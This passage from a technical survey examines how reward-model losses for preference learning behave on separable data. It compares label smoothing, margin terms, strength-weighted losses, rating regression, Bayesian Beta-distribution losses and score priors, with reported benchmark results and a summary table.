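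Two other changes alter the direction of growth. The first multiplies the gap g inside the loss by a factor Δ, giving log(1 + exp(−Δg)). Kini and colleagues prove that such factors change the margins between classes in the limit. For comparisons, the condition w·z_i ≥ 1 becomes Δ_i(w·z_i) ≥ 1, so a weak preference with Δ_i = 3 requires a third of the gap that a strong preference with Δ_i = 1 does.

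Early in training, the same factor has the opposite effect because it also multiplies the gradient. If the two gaps are separate parameters, the weak pair's gap grows three times as fast at first and stays larger until about t = 3, so a one-epoch run could end with the strengths in the wrong order. Kini and colleagues found the same reversal between classes and suggest adding constants inside the loss to counter it early on.

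The second option is a loss with a heavier tail, such as 1/g, although this makes scores grow faster. Under 1/g, the gap of a pair with weight Q grows in proportion to the cube root of Qt, so a pair with eight times the weight always has twice the gap. *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions* (2023) proves the corresponding result for linear models with many features. In *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021), weighted losses of this kind beat weighted cross-entropy on two unbalanced image sets, even with early stopping.

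Mohri and Zhong (2026) also argue in *Mind the Gap* that margin terms are necessary. They prove that without one, a loss close to its minimum does not guarantee a correct ranking. Their proof uses two responses so similar that no network in the family can separate their scores by more than a tiny amount. A network that gives both the same score then has almost the lowest possible loss but may have the order wrong. The theorem does not apply to a reward model whose head can grow freely, because scaling up the head turns any nonzero gap into a large one. It is more relevant to short runs and restricted weights. Their method makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the responses, and its policies had a win rate of 58.5 percent in direct comparisons.

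### Labels that record the strength of a preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia, 2025) provides the best direct comparison of margins, weights and ratings. Three to five annotators judged whether the preferred response in each pair was slightly better, better or much better, coded as 1, 2 and 3. They also rated each response separately for helpfulness. The table gives RewardBench accuracy for a model with 70 billion parameters. In the last column, the model was trained first on ratings and then on comparisons.

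| Training loss | From the language model | From the ratings model |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Logistic with the strength as a margin term | 91.5% | 93.0% |
| Logistic multiplied by the strength | 92.7% | 93.7% |
| Squared error on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% | |

Multiplying the loss by the strength worked better than subtracting a margin, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later data set in the series, kept this method. Since neither method changes the limiting direction, the benefit must come from early training. The differences are also small for a test with 2,985 comparisons.

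Before training, the researchers removed the 10 percent of pairs that annotators disagreed on most, and then the pairs whose average strength rounded to zero. This makes the labels more reliable but discards the pairs whose conflicting labels could have kept the scores finite. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes an alternative, which is to use the share of votes as the label. If three votes split 2 to 1, the loss is lowest when the scores differ by log 2, or about 0.69.

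Unanimous votes still give no finite limit, and three annotators are unanimous on 37 percent of pairs where each has a 70 percent chance of preferring the same item. Adding one imaginary vote for each side makes the limit finite. A 3–0 result then counts as 4–1 and gives a score gap of 1.39, while a 2–1 result counts as 3–2 and gives 0.41. Unlike label smoothing with a fixed ε, this keeps some of the difference between unanimous and contested pairs.

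Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model* that estimating a preference frequency between 30 and 70 percent to within 10 points takes 28 to 97 labels per pair, depending on the frequency and the confidence required. They recommend training a first reward model and keeping only the pairs with large score gaps. They tested this by having GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the original labels less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, compared with 83 percent in the fifth with the largest. The filter probably removes many wrong labels, but the pairs it keeps are even easier to separate, so their scores can still grow without limit.

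Another approach uses judgments about which of two preferences is stronger. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) set the stronger pair's margin to the weaker pair's current gap. When the weaker pair's gap grows, the stronger pair's margin rises, which pushes its gap up too. Their losses fluctuated and could explode until they computed the margins from a slowly changing copy of the model and clipped them to a fixed range, which does not limit the scores.

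They tested the method with DPO, using preference strengths derived from existing ratings. When they paired preferences so that each was the stronger one equally often, test accuracy was about 8 points higher than for the nearest alternative. When they paired preferences at random, the score gaps tracked the true strengths better, but accuracy was lower. The balanced pairing gained accuracy on weak preferences and lost it on strong ones, so its higher overall accuracy did not mean its scores were more informative.

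A reward model can also supply its own margins. *ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) bases the margin on how much more probability the model's language head assigns to the preferred response than to the rejected one. Its role-playing reward model ranked responses 13 percent better than an ordinary one, but it also trained on additional data it selected itself. The margin adds no outside information about the strength of the preference, so an error in the model's confidence can reinforce itself.

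### Regression on ratings

Squared error on ratings gives every response's score a finite target. If annotators rate two responses 4 and 3, the loss is lowest when their scores differ by 1, and if the ratings are 4 and 0, when they differ by 4. Ratings also give scores a common level across prompts. But the gaps are in rating points, so they need calibration before the logistic function can turn them into preference probabilities. Ratings can also miss small differences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5 percent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

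*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains two heads on the same features, one with the logistic loss on comparisons and one with squared error on ratings of several qualities. The logistic head still has no finite limit on separable data, because its weights can grow while the other head stays fixed. But two preferred responses with different ratings need different features to fit those ratings, so the two-point arrangement is no longer optimal.

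In tests with a 2-billion-parameter model and unfamiliar prompts, policies trained on this reward model kept improving according to a larger gold model, as did best-of-n sampling with up to 405 draws. Averaging the scores of two separately trained models worked less well, and in best-of-n sampling it did worse than using comparisons alone. Sharing features therefore seems to matter, though these runs do not show what happens to the features over many epochs. A theorem in the paper bounds the average rating score from below by the comparison score, but it assumes that both heads have reached their best weights, which the logistic head cannot do on separable data.

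### Bayesian reward models

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, replace the single predicted probability for a pair with a Beta distribution over possible probabilities. The network outputs two numbers per response. The first determines the mean of the distribution through the usual score gap, and the second determines how concentrated it is. The loss is

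−(average of log z) + λ KL(q‖uniform),

where z is the chance that people prefer the preferred response, q is the model's distribution for z, and the KL term penalises distance from a uniform distribution.

The proof that this loss has a finite minimum combines its two terms. Apart from a constant, they equal λ times the KL divergence from q to a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + 1/λ and 1. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best solution is unique. Its mean corresponds to a gap of

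log(1 + 1/λ).

The uniform distribution acts like one imaginary vote for each response, and the label acts like 1/λ votes for the winner. The gap is 0.69 at λ = 1 and 2.4 at λ = 0.1. This penalty resists growth more strongly than the others. Near certainty, its resistance increases in inverse proportion to the predicted chance of the opposite choice, while the resistance from label smoothing stays constant.

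As with label smoothing, the best gap is the same for every pair, with one exception. This reward model is also given N example comparisons before it scores a response, and one version divides λ by N. With λ = 0.1, the best gap then rises from 2.4 for one example to 5.1 for 16, but it still doesn't depend on how clear or contested the preference is.

To test the model, the researchers reversed a share of the examples and measured whether its judgments reversed in the same proportion. With 32 examples, the average error was 0.26 for the ordinary loss, 0.25 for the new loss without the KL term, 0.14 with a fixed λ and 0.10 with λ divided by N, so the KL term produced the improvement. In a separate test, a policy trained on this reward model solved 53.8 percent of a set of mathematics problems at λ = 0.1 and 50.2 percent at λ = 0.5. A policy trained on an ordinary reward model solved 51.4 percent.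 The reward models trained for only one epoch.

When the network can set its outputs freely for each pair, Hong, Tang and Wang's theorem guarantees finite score gaps but not a correct order. Their conclusion that the theorem guarantees protection against overoptimisation therefore goes further than the theorem supports.

A prior can also apply directly to the scores. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, have a language model write eight arguments about a moral dilemma and judge all 28 pairs. They then estimate each argument's strength using a Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. Without a prior, an argument that wins every comparison would get an infinite strength, so they add a symmetric prior that pulls all strengths towards a neutral value.

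One simple prior of this kind adds one win and one loss for each response against an imaginary opponent with a score of 0. The win graph then has arrows in both directions between every response and this opponent, so Ford's condition for finite scores always holds. A response that beats seven opponents with scores of 0 gets a score of log 8, about 2.1, and one that beats a single such opponent gets about 0.7. In the earlier example with three arms, arm 3 wins its only comparison with arm 1, and the prior shrinks arm 3's lead from infinity to about 0.6. The order is still wrong, but the lead is now small, in keeping with the limited evidence.

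### How the changes compare

The table assumes separable data, except where it mentions repeated or conflicting labels.

| Change | Finite limit? | What information survives | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | Yes, a gap of 2.2 | Order; compressed vote shares | Same confidence for every single-label pair |
| Squared score penalty, weight 0.01 | Yes, a gap of about 3.4 | Order; nearly exact vote shares | Loses differences between prompts |
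| Margin term or weight per pair | No, and same direction | Constant differences between gaps | Strength labels |
| Factor on the gap inside the loss | No, but new direction | Ratios between gaps | Strength labels; reversed effect early on |
| Repeated labels | Only where votes conflict | Strength of contested preferences | Several labels per pair |
| Regression on ratings | Yes | Strength and level across prompts | A rating for every response; misses small differences |
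| Beta distribution with a KL term | Yes, log(1 + 1/λ) | Order; number of examples | Second output; choice of λ |
| Prior on each score | Yes | Order; amount of evidence | Shrinks well-founded scores too |
| Early stopping | No, but training ends first | Patterns that many pairs share | Held-out comparisons; low scores for rare responses |
| Weight decay | Yes, after millions of steps at typical settings | Order; vote shares | Little effect in short runs |
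| Iterative Data Smoothing | Yes, but zero where labels conflict | Gaps of well-studied pairs, for a time | Needs early stopping |
| Sum-to-zero penalty | No | Order; a common average | Very little |
| Prompt-aware utilities | Only with bounded scores | The spread chosen for each type of prompt | Someone must classify the prompts |
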